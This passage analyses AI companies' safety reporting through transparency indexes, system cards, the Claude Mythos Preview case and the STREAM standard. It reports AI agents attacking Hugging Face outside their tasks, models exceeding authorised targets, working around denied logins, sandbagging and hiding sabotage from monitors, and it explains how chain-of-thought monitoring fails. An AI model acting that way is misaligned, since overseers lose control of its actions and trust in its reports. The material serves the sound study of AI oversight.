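The information-sharing domain covers more than the quality of system cards. Two of its ten indicators are whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model in a product) and whether it publishes a description of how the model should behave. Anthropic was the only company to publish both, which helps explain its B+. OpenAI published a description of intended behaviour, and xAI published some system prompts.

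The other eight indicators cover international commitments, voluntary reporting, incidents and attitudes to regulation. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety, and another is its public stance on AI laws. The reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and for its ties to a political fundraising group. A company could publish excellent safety reports and still lose marks here for disagreeing with the institute on policy.

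The risk-assessment domain covers dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation and outside testing, which make up most of what a reader would look for in a system card. The three leading companies all received a C+. Reviewers praised OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks and Anthropic for its tests of autonomous research and deceptive behaviour. However, they found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute selected, and that almost none had obtained independent review of its own evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use of a model, and it reported that the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use.

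One reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing", or presenting work as progress on safety when it does little to improve safety. The reviewer said companies advertise their products as safer than rivals' when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. A ranking can encourage this. Anthropic can truthfully say that it came first, but it did so with a C+, and it received a D+ for existential safety.

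Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. The Stanford checklist barely covers such commitments. The panel considers them, which is the index's advantage but also makes its overall grade hard to read as a measure of disclosure.

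### Companies that did not answer, and Mistral's objection

Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, although xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition. The institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reported that five of eight companies responded for that edition.

A company that doesn't answer the survey can lose marks in two ways. Taking part is one of the information-sharing indicators, and the institute also uses the survey to learn things that companies don't publish. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, had not published whistleblowing policies, but they supplied details through the survey or other published material. Reviewers had no such details for Mistral. Answering doesn't guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai answered and received the same D for information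 sharing as Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

Mistral, which releases open models, came last in its first appearance in the index. According to NDTV, the company told AFP that the framework did not suit how it develops those models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he was disappointed by the result and that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

The objection has some merit. Once people can run a model on their own computers, the developer can no longer watch for misuse or add a filter, and it may not know what instructions the model receives. Indicators about system prompts and about stopping users from removing safeguards are suited to a company that runs its model as a service.

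But many of Mistral's low marks have little to do with open release. The institute found that Mistral had not published a safety framework, and the reviewers found little of substance in its risk assessment. A company can test an open model for biological misuse before release, and arguably has more reason to than with a closed model, because it can't withdraw an open one afterwards. NDTV also notes that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek produce open models, and all three scored slightly higher than Mistral.

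The Stanford results weaken the objection further. Developers of open models outscored developers of closed models on average in 2025, and IBM scored 95 with an open model. Mistral scored 18 for a closed model, with no points for disclosure about the data, computing power or other resources behind it. Mistral's low transparency doesn't seem to depend on whether it releases an open or a closed model.

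### Counting products and releases

A score for a whole company can hide large differences between its products. This matters especially for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with access to a browser, files or other software. The AI Agent Index covered 30 agents, with 45 fields of information for each. Of these 1,350 fields, 198 (about 15%) were empty.

That figure suggests fairly complete documentation, but only four of the 30 agents had their own system card. A card for the underlying model may not be a good substitute, because it may not cover what happens when the model can send emails or delete files. Counting empty fields also gives each field the same weight, so a product could have most fields filled and still lack the document a safety-minded customer would want first.

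SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reviewed 857 releases by Chinese developers and found safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Developers had published these results at or before launch for only nine releases, about 1% of the total.

SemiAnalysis did not make the same count for American releases, so its figures cannot show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones. A fair comparison would need the same definition of a release for both countries. If every small variant of a model counts as a separate release, a developer with one long report and 20 variants will look very secretive. The American reports described so far come from a few of the largest companies, so comparing them with all 857 Chinese releases would be misleading.

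A developer may also have run a test without publishing the result. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation for this reason. Chinese rules require providers of some AI services to carry out security assessments before deployment and file information with the authorities, and a recommended national standard sets out the method. Developers may have given regulators results that customers never see. Those results would not supply the missing results on catastrophic risks, because the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses them.

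Other studies score safety frameworks. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, has scored twelve companies' frameworks. Its four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, how it reduces them, and who has authority over the process. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings in its safety-frameworks domain but lets its reviewers decide the grades.

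A framework score measures how well a company has written down its plans. It includes no results for any model, and a company can score well for detail even as its promises weaken. The institute's reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of those they read and gave it the highest grade in the domain, a B-. One reviewer also wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had undermined frameworks across the industry. The reviewers found few numerical thresholds in any company's framework, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had broken its own rules.

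### DeepSeek in two rankings

Eight companies appear in both the Stanford index and the Future of Life Institute's. The table also shows how many of the Stanford index's ten points for risks and model safeguards each company earned.

| Company | Stanford total, 2025 | Risks and model safeguards, out of 10 | Institute's overall score, 2026 | Institute's grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
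| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 2.66 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 2.01 | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 2.28 | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 0.47 | D- |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0.87 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | 0.33 | D- |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0.65 | D |

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, ranks fourth of these eight on the Stanford index and seventh on the institute's. Its one-point lead over Meta on the Stanford index is too small to matter, but the institute grades Meta much higher, giving it a D+ and DeepSeek an F.

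The difference comes mostly from what earns points in each index. The Stanford researchers scored DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and gave DeepSeek three of the four points for information about the model itself. OpenAI and Google earned none of those points. DeepSeek also disclosed how long the final training run took, what hardware it used and how it divided computing power between teams. Only IBM and Writer disclosed more about computing. These facts are useful to researchers and competitors, but a customer can learn little from them about whether the model will help with a cyberattack.

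The two studies largely agree about DeepSeek on matters closer to safety. DeepSeek scored no points in the Stanford index for monitoring after release or for safeguards that protect downstream users. The institute found no safety framework and no published whistleblowing policy, and its reviewers saw almost nothing to assess in DeepSeek's risk testing.

The gap is probably wider because DeepSeek cooperated more with the Stanford researchers than with the institute. It did not write a report for the Stanford researchers, but it replied when they sent it their provisional scores. It never answered the institute's survey. The dates also differ, since the Stanford researchers assessed a model from early 2025 and the institute used evidence gathered up to June 2026.

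The Stanford index is the better of the two rankings for finding out whether a company has disclosed a specific fact, because each point corresponds to a definite question whose answer readers can inspect. Its researchers also publish how often their coders agreed. The institute's grades cover more of what matters for severe risks, and it kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so changes in the questions are less of a problem. But nobody outside the institute can check how far its reviewers agreed, and a company's grade could change because a reviewer weighted the indicators differently.

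A high score in either index is weak evidence that a model is safe. IBM earned a Stanford point for publishing risk results that included 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal information, on a test where higher is better. It would have earned the same point if both scores had been 0.40. This is sensible in a transparency index, because a company shouldn't lose points for admitting a bad result. But a dangerous model with thorough documentation can therefore outscore a safe model that has little documentation.

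IBM's near-perfect total is also partly due to careful preparation. In 2025 the researchers gave companies examples of satisfactory answers for the first time, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed their format. Examples make answers easier to compare, but they also make it easier for a company to score highly if it assigns enough staff to the task.

The institute comes closer to measuring safety in its current-harms domain, where reviewers consider real incidents and results on outside benchmarks. Reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud did better than expected on the benchmarks, even though it published little about risk testing. But one reviewer called passing such benchmarks a matter of "basic functionality", and strong scores coexisted with lawsuits over serious harm. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify the results companies report about their own models and must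 assume that official reports are truthful.

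## How safety reports differ between developers' launches

In 2025, safety reports often came out weeks after customers could first use a model, and OpenAI decided not to write a system card for one widely used model. An annual index cannot show whether a report was available at launch.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

The table lists five launches from that year.

| Product | Launch | Safety report | Lag | Developer's explanation |
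|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February | System card, 25 February | 23 days | Card came out when OpenAI opened the tool to more subscribers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | Model card, mid-April | About three weeks | An "experimental" release |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April | Brief model card, 5 April | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card | Not applicable | "Not a frontier model" |
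| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Model card, 20 August | Six weeks | None at launch |

In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on the Gemini case while it was still unresolved. On 2 April a Google spokesperson told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published it. Google's head of product for Gemini separately said the company considered the release experimental.

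When reporters asked for Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results, Google called the model experimental. The White House commitments of 2023, which cover models that surpass the industry's best, make no exception for experimental releases. Nolan and Kahn thought the model was almost certainly covered because Google had advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

OpenAI had a better argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It already sold more capable reasoning models, so the 2023 promise arguably didn't apply. But GPT-4.1's customers, software developers, still needed safety information, because a new model can have weak safeguards even if it isn't the most capable on the market. OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a web page a month later.

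Testing may have been done on time even when the report is late. Google said it tested its model before the launch, and an adviser to xAI said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4. Customers had to trust both statements until the model cards appeared. Google didn't answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had given earlier versions to the British institute. Google had promised at the Seoul summit to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

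A report published on time is not necessarily thorough. Meta published its Llama 4 card on launch day, but critics said it was too short and lacked detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep basic promises were releasing models too quickly. He wanted lawmakers to impose requirements that companies could not avoid.

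### Flagship launches since then

By September 2026, developers normally published some kind of model card for a flagship model. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns these documents into trading cards, covers 28 models from nine developers. It includes xAI's Grok 4.6, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28. The project dates its entries by month, so readers can't use them to tell whether a card was available on launch day. A model's inclusion also reveals little about severe risks, because a model card can list intended uses and benchmark scores without any dangerous-capability results.

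Four larger developers have published enough to compare in more detail. Google's entry dates from November 2025, and the other three are from 2026.

| Launch | Form of the safety report | Risk areas include | Developer's conclusion on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | System card of about 28,000 words, plus a seven-point overview | Cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour, evasion of monitoring | Critical for cyberattacks, released with stronger safeguards |
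| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July) | System card of more than 190 pages | Chemical and biological weapons, influence campaigns, reckless behaviour | CB-1 as a precaution, below CB-2 |
| Muse Spark (Meta, April) | One large report with scorecards and appendices | Chemistry and biology, harmful content, model behaviour | Probably high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, acceptable after them |
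| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | Short model card, severe-risk report, methods supplement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research, manipulation | No critical capability level reached |

Google's conclusion is the most reassuring, but it is also the hardest to assess from the model card alone, because Google defines its capability levels in the separate severe-risk report. Meta's conclusion is more informative about the model itself because it gives the risk before and after safeguards. As Samadi explains, this separates what Muse Spark can do from what Meta expects users to get out of it. Meta's case for release then depends on the safeguards, so readers need good evidence that they work.

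OpenAI named three outside testers in the Astra card. One was Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses. It tried 1,810 attacks that used instructions hidden in a web page or file to try to make the model do something harmful. OpenAI reported that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also published less favorable findings from Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

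OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is more selective. It describes a test based on a July 2026 incident in which the company's agents left their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and planted an easier route to the answer in surrounding infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went outside its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

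The result is impressive, but OpenAI warns in the card that the test covers only two planted services and doesn't establish that Astra would respect other boundaries. The main text of the launch post also leaves out the UK institute's simulation, in which Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise.

A second pair of tests follows the same pattern. In one, a monitoring program has just blocked a command, and the launch post reports that Astra never tried to get around the block. In the other, the obstacle comes from the working environment, such as a denied login. According to the OpenAI card, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, a large improvement on Sol's 64%, and most of the situations had low stakes. Still, the launch post omits this second result, which would be more useful than the first to a customer deciding what Astra may access.

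Unlike the safety overview, the launch post compares Astra with another company's models, in support of OpenAI's claim that Astra is the most aligned model in the world. OpenAI reported that on an in-house test of harmful side effects during computer use, Astra had a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Opus 5. It ran all the models on the same generic software, without the extra protections that OpenAI's own customers normally get. That makes the comparison fairer, but OpenAI wrote the test, and the results table gives no score for Google's model. The results are reasonable evidence that Astra is more careful than Anthropic's models at one kind of work, but they are too narrow to establish that it is the most aligned model in the world.

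### Page counts

According to page counts that circulated in July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 card was 319 pages long, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card was 77 and Google's Gemini 3 card was 26. Comparing the developers by these page counts is misleading, even if every count is right.

The Fable 5 card also covers Mythos 5, the restricted form of the same model, and a good part of its length does not concern danger. For example, Anthropic corrected section 8.15.4, which had misdescribed how it graded BenchCAD, a benchmark of professional work. Google spreads its material over three documents, so the page count of any one understates how much it published. OpenAI's recent cards are web pages, so their page count depends on how someone prints them.

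Cards can also get longer without adding information about the model in their title. The Astra card is longer now than it was on 3 September, but much of the added material covers other products.

Samadi argues that length can make a report harder to understand, and that a dense report like Meta's can give readers confidence before they understand its limits. He suggests checking instead whether an outsider can follow the argument. A reader should be able to find out which capability the developer tested, which threshold it applied, what the safeguards changed and what risk remains. A 30-page report could do this well, while a 300-page report could fail if the decisive result is hard to find or if the summary and the relevant chapter describe it differently.

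### What OpenAI said about monitoring Astra

OpenAI's account of its ability to monitor Astra has this second problem. Like other reasoning models, Astra writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI uses other models to check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. It found that Astra's "monitorability", meaning how well such monitoring can detect what a model is doing, was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

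The company published this finding in three places on the same day.

| | Launch post | Safety overview | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence | One paragraph late in the post | Fifth of seven points | A full chapter |
| Size of the change | "Harder to monitor" | "Decreased" | "Substantial decrease" |
| Tests behind it | Tests that told Astra to evade monitoring | Largely tests of that kind | Tests with and without such instructions |
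| Main worry | The decline, which OpenAI takes seriously | Astra can deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes hide sabotage | Also, Astra sometimes tries to evade a monitor merely because it knows of one |

In the system card, OpenAI reports a decline under ordinary conditions as well as when someone tells Astra to hide its reasoning. A reader of the launch post would conclude that the problem arises only with that instruction and, since few customers would give it, that most are unlikely to be affected.

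In those tests, Astra carried out a task, and a second model then answered a question about what Astra had done. For instance, the testers might give Astra a hint and ask the second model whether it had affected Astra's answer. The second model saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything. It did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both when it saw only the chain of thought and when it saw everything. OpenAI gives its monitor access to everything when it monitors customers' use of Astra.

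The main reason is that Astra's reasoning is shorter, and sometimes almost absent, so there is less to read. When its reasoning was as long as Sol's, most of the gap closed, but not all of it. In one set of health questions, the testers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the intervention.

Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because in two sets of tests Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. But in one test where both models had to leak confidential figures in secret, Astra scored higher because it hid them more clumsily.

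OpenAI also tested how well Astra could control what it writes while reasoning. It gave models a problem and an arbitrary rule for the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told it to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk with a mug on it and then answered correctly. A model that can control its written reasoning on request might also be able to do so to avoid detection.

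OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may apply mostly to harmful acts that need little thought. In tests of sabotage, a sensitive monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly everything. The monitoring system in actual use did less well, and Astra had some success keeping its sabotage below the priority at which the system alerts the security team.

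The three texts also differ on causes. In the launch post, OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. In the card, OpenAI says it is still investigating why that control increased. It says that if later models decline in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept a decline "beyond a limit" but gives no figure in that passage, so outsiders would have trouble telling when OpenAI had reached the limit.

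OpenAI argues for releasing Astra anyway because it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on reading the model's chain of thought, because a tester can see whether a model attacked a forbidden server. But OpenAI did judge the chain of thought to count serious flags in its coding simulation, so Astra could receive fewer flags without behaving better if it writes down less that is incriminating. OpenAI tells readers to interpret its alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring, but doesn't estimate how much of the fall in flags those limits might explain.

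The choice of document affected the news coverage. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported, in wording close to the launch post's, that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* drew on the card and quoted both the "substantial decrease" and the lower results when monitors could see everything. Readers of the two articles would have formed different ideas of when the problem occurs.

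OpenAI would have found it hard to say nothing, because reports shortly before the launch suggested that Astra used recurrent depth, which moves some reasoning into internal calculations that nobody can read as text. According to Rediff, Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research called this the worst development for AI safety and security so far. He had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack and said the investigators had relied heavily on reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the concern came from "confused reporting" and that the architectural change was more limited than some reports implied. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but attributed this to other causes.

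Greenblatt asked for more details of the architecture and an independent assessment. In the card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. An outsider would need to see the internal comparison this claim is based on to judge it.

Despite these faults, OpenAI's disclosure was substantial. The company reported bad news about a new flagship on launch day, in enough detail for readers to notice that its own summary was too mild. By the unravelling argument, silence would have hurt OpenAI because informed critics had already asked about the problem in public. OpenAI would have been under less pressure to disclose a problem that nobody outside the company had thought to ask about.

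### Claude Mythos Preview and the marketing charge

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. In the model's 244-page system card, the company attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. It would instead give the model to a limited set of partners to defend important software against attack, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first system card for a model it did not offer commercially.

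Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview helped to justify holding the model back, whereas such reports normally help to justify a release. Readers outside the programme could not try the model. *Overview*, an outsider's summary of the report, lists a success rate of 84% for Mythos Preview on a test of attacks using previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6, which was two months old. According to the summary, Anthropic held the model back because of these cyber capabilities, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to.

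Critics suspected that Anthropic was advertising Mythos by calling it too dangerous to sell, since the claim implied that the model was extraordinarily powerful and the company was expected to offer shares to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* notes that no major developer had held back a model as too dangerous since OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. That precedent gave some reason for doubt, because OpenAI released the full GPT-2 later that year and the model was very weak by current standards.

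The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that he saw no reason to believe Mythos Preview was unique and that it was unclear how much of an advance it represented. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Schneier also objected that Anthropic was deciding by itself whose software to protect first. He argued that the company would miss things and that people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences.

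Aisle's experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Fortune (2026) explained that Aisle's researchers already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and gave the models those pieces. Anthropic appears to have pointed Mythos at whole programs. If a program divides into 10,000 pieces and five contain a serious flaw, a small model that recognises all five but wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce about 200 false alarms, and someone must check each one.

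The experiment is still relevant to Anthropic's case for secrecy. Experts told Fortune that an attacker could conceivably build a system that splits up a program and feeds the pieces to a small model one by one. If such a system works well enough, withholding Mythos gives defenders less time than Anthropic hoped. Aisle did not demonstrate one, so its results don't show how much time defenders would have.

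Outside tests offer the best reply to the marketing charge. *Overview* reports that external testers found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a private cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but it doesn't settle whether withholding the model was right, or whether the public learned of the danger in a proportionate way. Scientific American found that cybersecurity experts agreed the capabilities mattered, but not all of them accepted the most alarming claims.

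Anthropic's decision also meant giving up general sales of its best model, which makes the claim more credible than a boast in a launch post. But in June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, and gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. A two-month delay, during which selected customers had access, is a modest sacrifice, especially if the company needed the time to build the safeguards anyway.

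In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Newport proposed discounting AI companies' own claims almost entirely until outsiders can verify them. This is sensible for claims of extraordinary power, which attract customers and investors even when the company presents them as warnings, but not for everything in a system card. OpenAI gained little from reporting that Astra was harder to monitor, and a reader who ignored that finding until someone else confirmed it would have missed useful information.

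A developer can use the same test result to promote a model and to warn about its dangers. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's launch post for Astra lists the model's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, next to its mathematics scores. Later, the post cites the same score as part of the evidence on a danger that requires stronger safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* similarly points out that the announcement promotes the ability to find flaws while OpenAI is still researching how to monitor the model. The article doesn't accuse OpenAI of insincerity, but recommends considering these two points together.

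### When a safety score measures capability

Capability can also be mistaken for safety in a less obvious way. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general progress in AI.

Researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined each model's scores into a single capability score. They used the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated how closely the models' scores on each safety benchmark correlated with their capability scores.

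Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' capability. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and on ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Capability alone did not explain resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) or the tendency to flatter users. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

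Suppose a safety score equals 20 plus 0.8 times a model's capability score. Raising capability from 50 to 75 would raise the safety score from 60 to 80, so a developer could truthfully announce its safest model yet without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing and recommended that researchers report how strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability.

The study gives reason to doubt that a better score reflects greater effort or skill in safety. But a correlation across many models cannot show that safety work on a particular model had no effect, and a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the cause.

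Newer system cards rely less on exam-style tests. Much of the Astra card covers the model's conduct, such as whether it attacks a forbidden server or works around a denied login. Not every safety measure improved with capability. Astra is more capable than Sol but harder to monitor, partly because it can now solve more problems without writing anything down.

The Astra card includes HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI describes as a test of both capability and safety for clinicians, and reports a score of 64.7 for Astra after the correction of 22 September. The launch post lists the same benchmark under science and health, with a score of 63.4. A higher score could come from better medical knowledge, more cautious advice or both, and the total score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

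Tests of conduct are weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model on similar situations. To reduce this risk, OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked commands and denied logins after Astra had finished training. It also took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data.

These tests are also less reliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, readers can treat the result much like one from a test the model saw in training. To check the flags in its coding simulation, the company excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check works only if Astra writes down its suspicions, and it writes down less of its reasoning than earlier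 models did.

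## Proposed standards for reporting safety evaluations

Developers have no common standard for describing safety tests, so OpenAI decided for itself how much to reveal about that check. It could have published the result without explaining which tasks it had excluded. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a commenter who called the lack of a standard reporting framework "one of the greatest barriers to AI accountability". Researchers, companies and governments have since proposed several standards. Some cover tests before a release, while others cover a model's use inside the company or the faults that people find later.

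### STREAM

STREAM is a detailed template for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published the first version in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. This version has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

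| Group | Criteria | What the developer writes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would show the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to bring out the model's best performance |
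| Performance | 3 | The scores, their margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why the developer made no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion on risk, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to study the results, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no single test has to meet all 28. For each criterion that applies, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. The information must be in the report itself. A developer that leaves out the experts' scores gets no credit for them, even if a reader could find them in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

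The interpretation criteria would change current reports the most. A developer would disclose how many days its safety team had between seeing the results and the launch, and whether anyone on the team objected to the conclusion. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, three of eight team members disagree with the risk rating, and the company explains who reviewed their objections.

STREAM measures only how well a developer describes a test, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using its score to judge whether a model is safe. But a full description lets a specialist see what was wrong with a poor test.

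### Twelve tasks out of forty

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model "stays below" a 40% danger threshold on a test of laboratory planning because it solved 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%. That score looks comfortably low.

The 40 tasks are a sample of the laboratory problems that someone might bring to the model. If they are a fair sample, the 95% interval for the model's success rate on such problems is about 18% to 45%, using the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions. The interval extends past 40%, so the result does not establish the developer's claim. A model that could solve exactly 40% of such problems would still score 12 or lower on about 13% of tests of this size.

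The whole interval would be below 40% if the model solved no more than nine of the 40 tasks. The developer could also use a longer test. If the model solved 30 of 100 tasks, its score would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about 22% to just under 40%. Running the same 40 tasks again would not have this effect, because it would average out the luck in the model's answers but would not show how the model handles other tasks.

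A reader would also need several facts that the developer's sentence leaves out.

| Missing information | How it could change the meaning of 30% |
|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | With better prompts or a search tool, the same model might solve more tasks. |
| Number of attempts | Suppose the model always solves 6 tasks, solves 12 others half the time and never solves the remaining 22. It averages 30% with one attempt at each task and 44% with five. |
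| Human baseline | If experts average 25%, the model is already ahead of them. If they average 80%, it is far behind. |
| Model version | The developer may have tested an earlier, weaker version than the one it released. |
| Safeguards on or off | If the model refused 8 tasks, it solved 12 of the 32 it attempted, or 37.5%. Someone who got around the refusals might get more. |
| Results left out | A second run with more time may have scored 50%. |

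Under STREAM, the developer would have to supply the first five. For the human baseline, it would also report how many experts took part, how long they had and whether it paid them to do well, because tired or unmotivated experts score lower, which makes the model look more dangerous by comparison.

STREAM does less to discourage developers from omitting results. Under STREAM, a developer must report the results of major variations on a test, such as runs with different safeguards, or state that it tried none. But graders can only score the tests that appear in the report, so a developer loses no points for omitting a whole test.

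Readers also need to know why the threshold is 40%. Under STREAM, the developer would explain its choice and say whether it set the threshold before seeing the score. Developers could still choose different thresholds, so two companies could complete the whole template and both report "below threshold" but mean different things. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes a common minimum, lists whether various models have reached a biological threshold, but each entry is the company's assessment against its own threshold.

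### Three reports marked against STREAM

Many of these gaps appear in real reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so their scores reflect what developers reported without it.

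OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. A report combining the best example of each criterion from all three developers' reports would have at least partly met 16 of 23. No report met the other seven, even partly. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a clear statement of which results would have reversed the conclusion.

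In at least one case, missing details hid a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later made both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide differences between strong models.

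Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison and found Gemini ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level with the experts on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test. Still, readers will probably worry more if they learn that a model is close to expert level than if they learn only that it beat its predecessor.

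Marking a report against STREAM still takes judgement. For the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, two of the three analysts usually scored each test separately before all three discussed it, while only one analyst made the first assessment of Google's report. The companies could then object. Three reports are too few to rank the industry. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

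No developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes an expert average and a threshold chosen in advance for its virology questions, both of which STREAM covers. However, Anthropic had already published thresholds for individual tests in the Opus 4 report, so the overlap is not evidence that it adopted STREAM.

### Sensitive details and the cost of reporting

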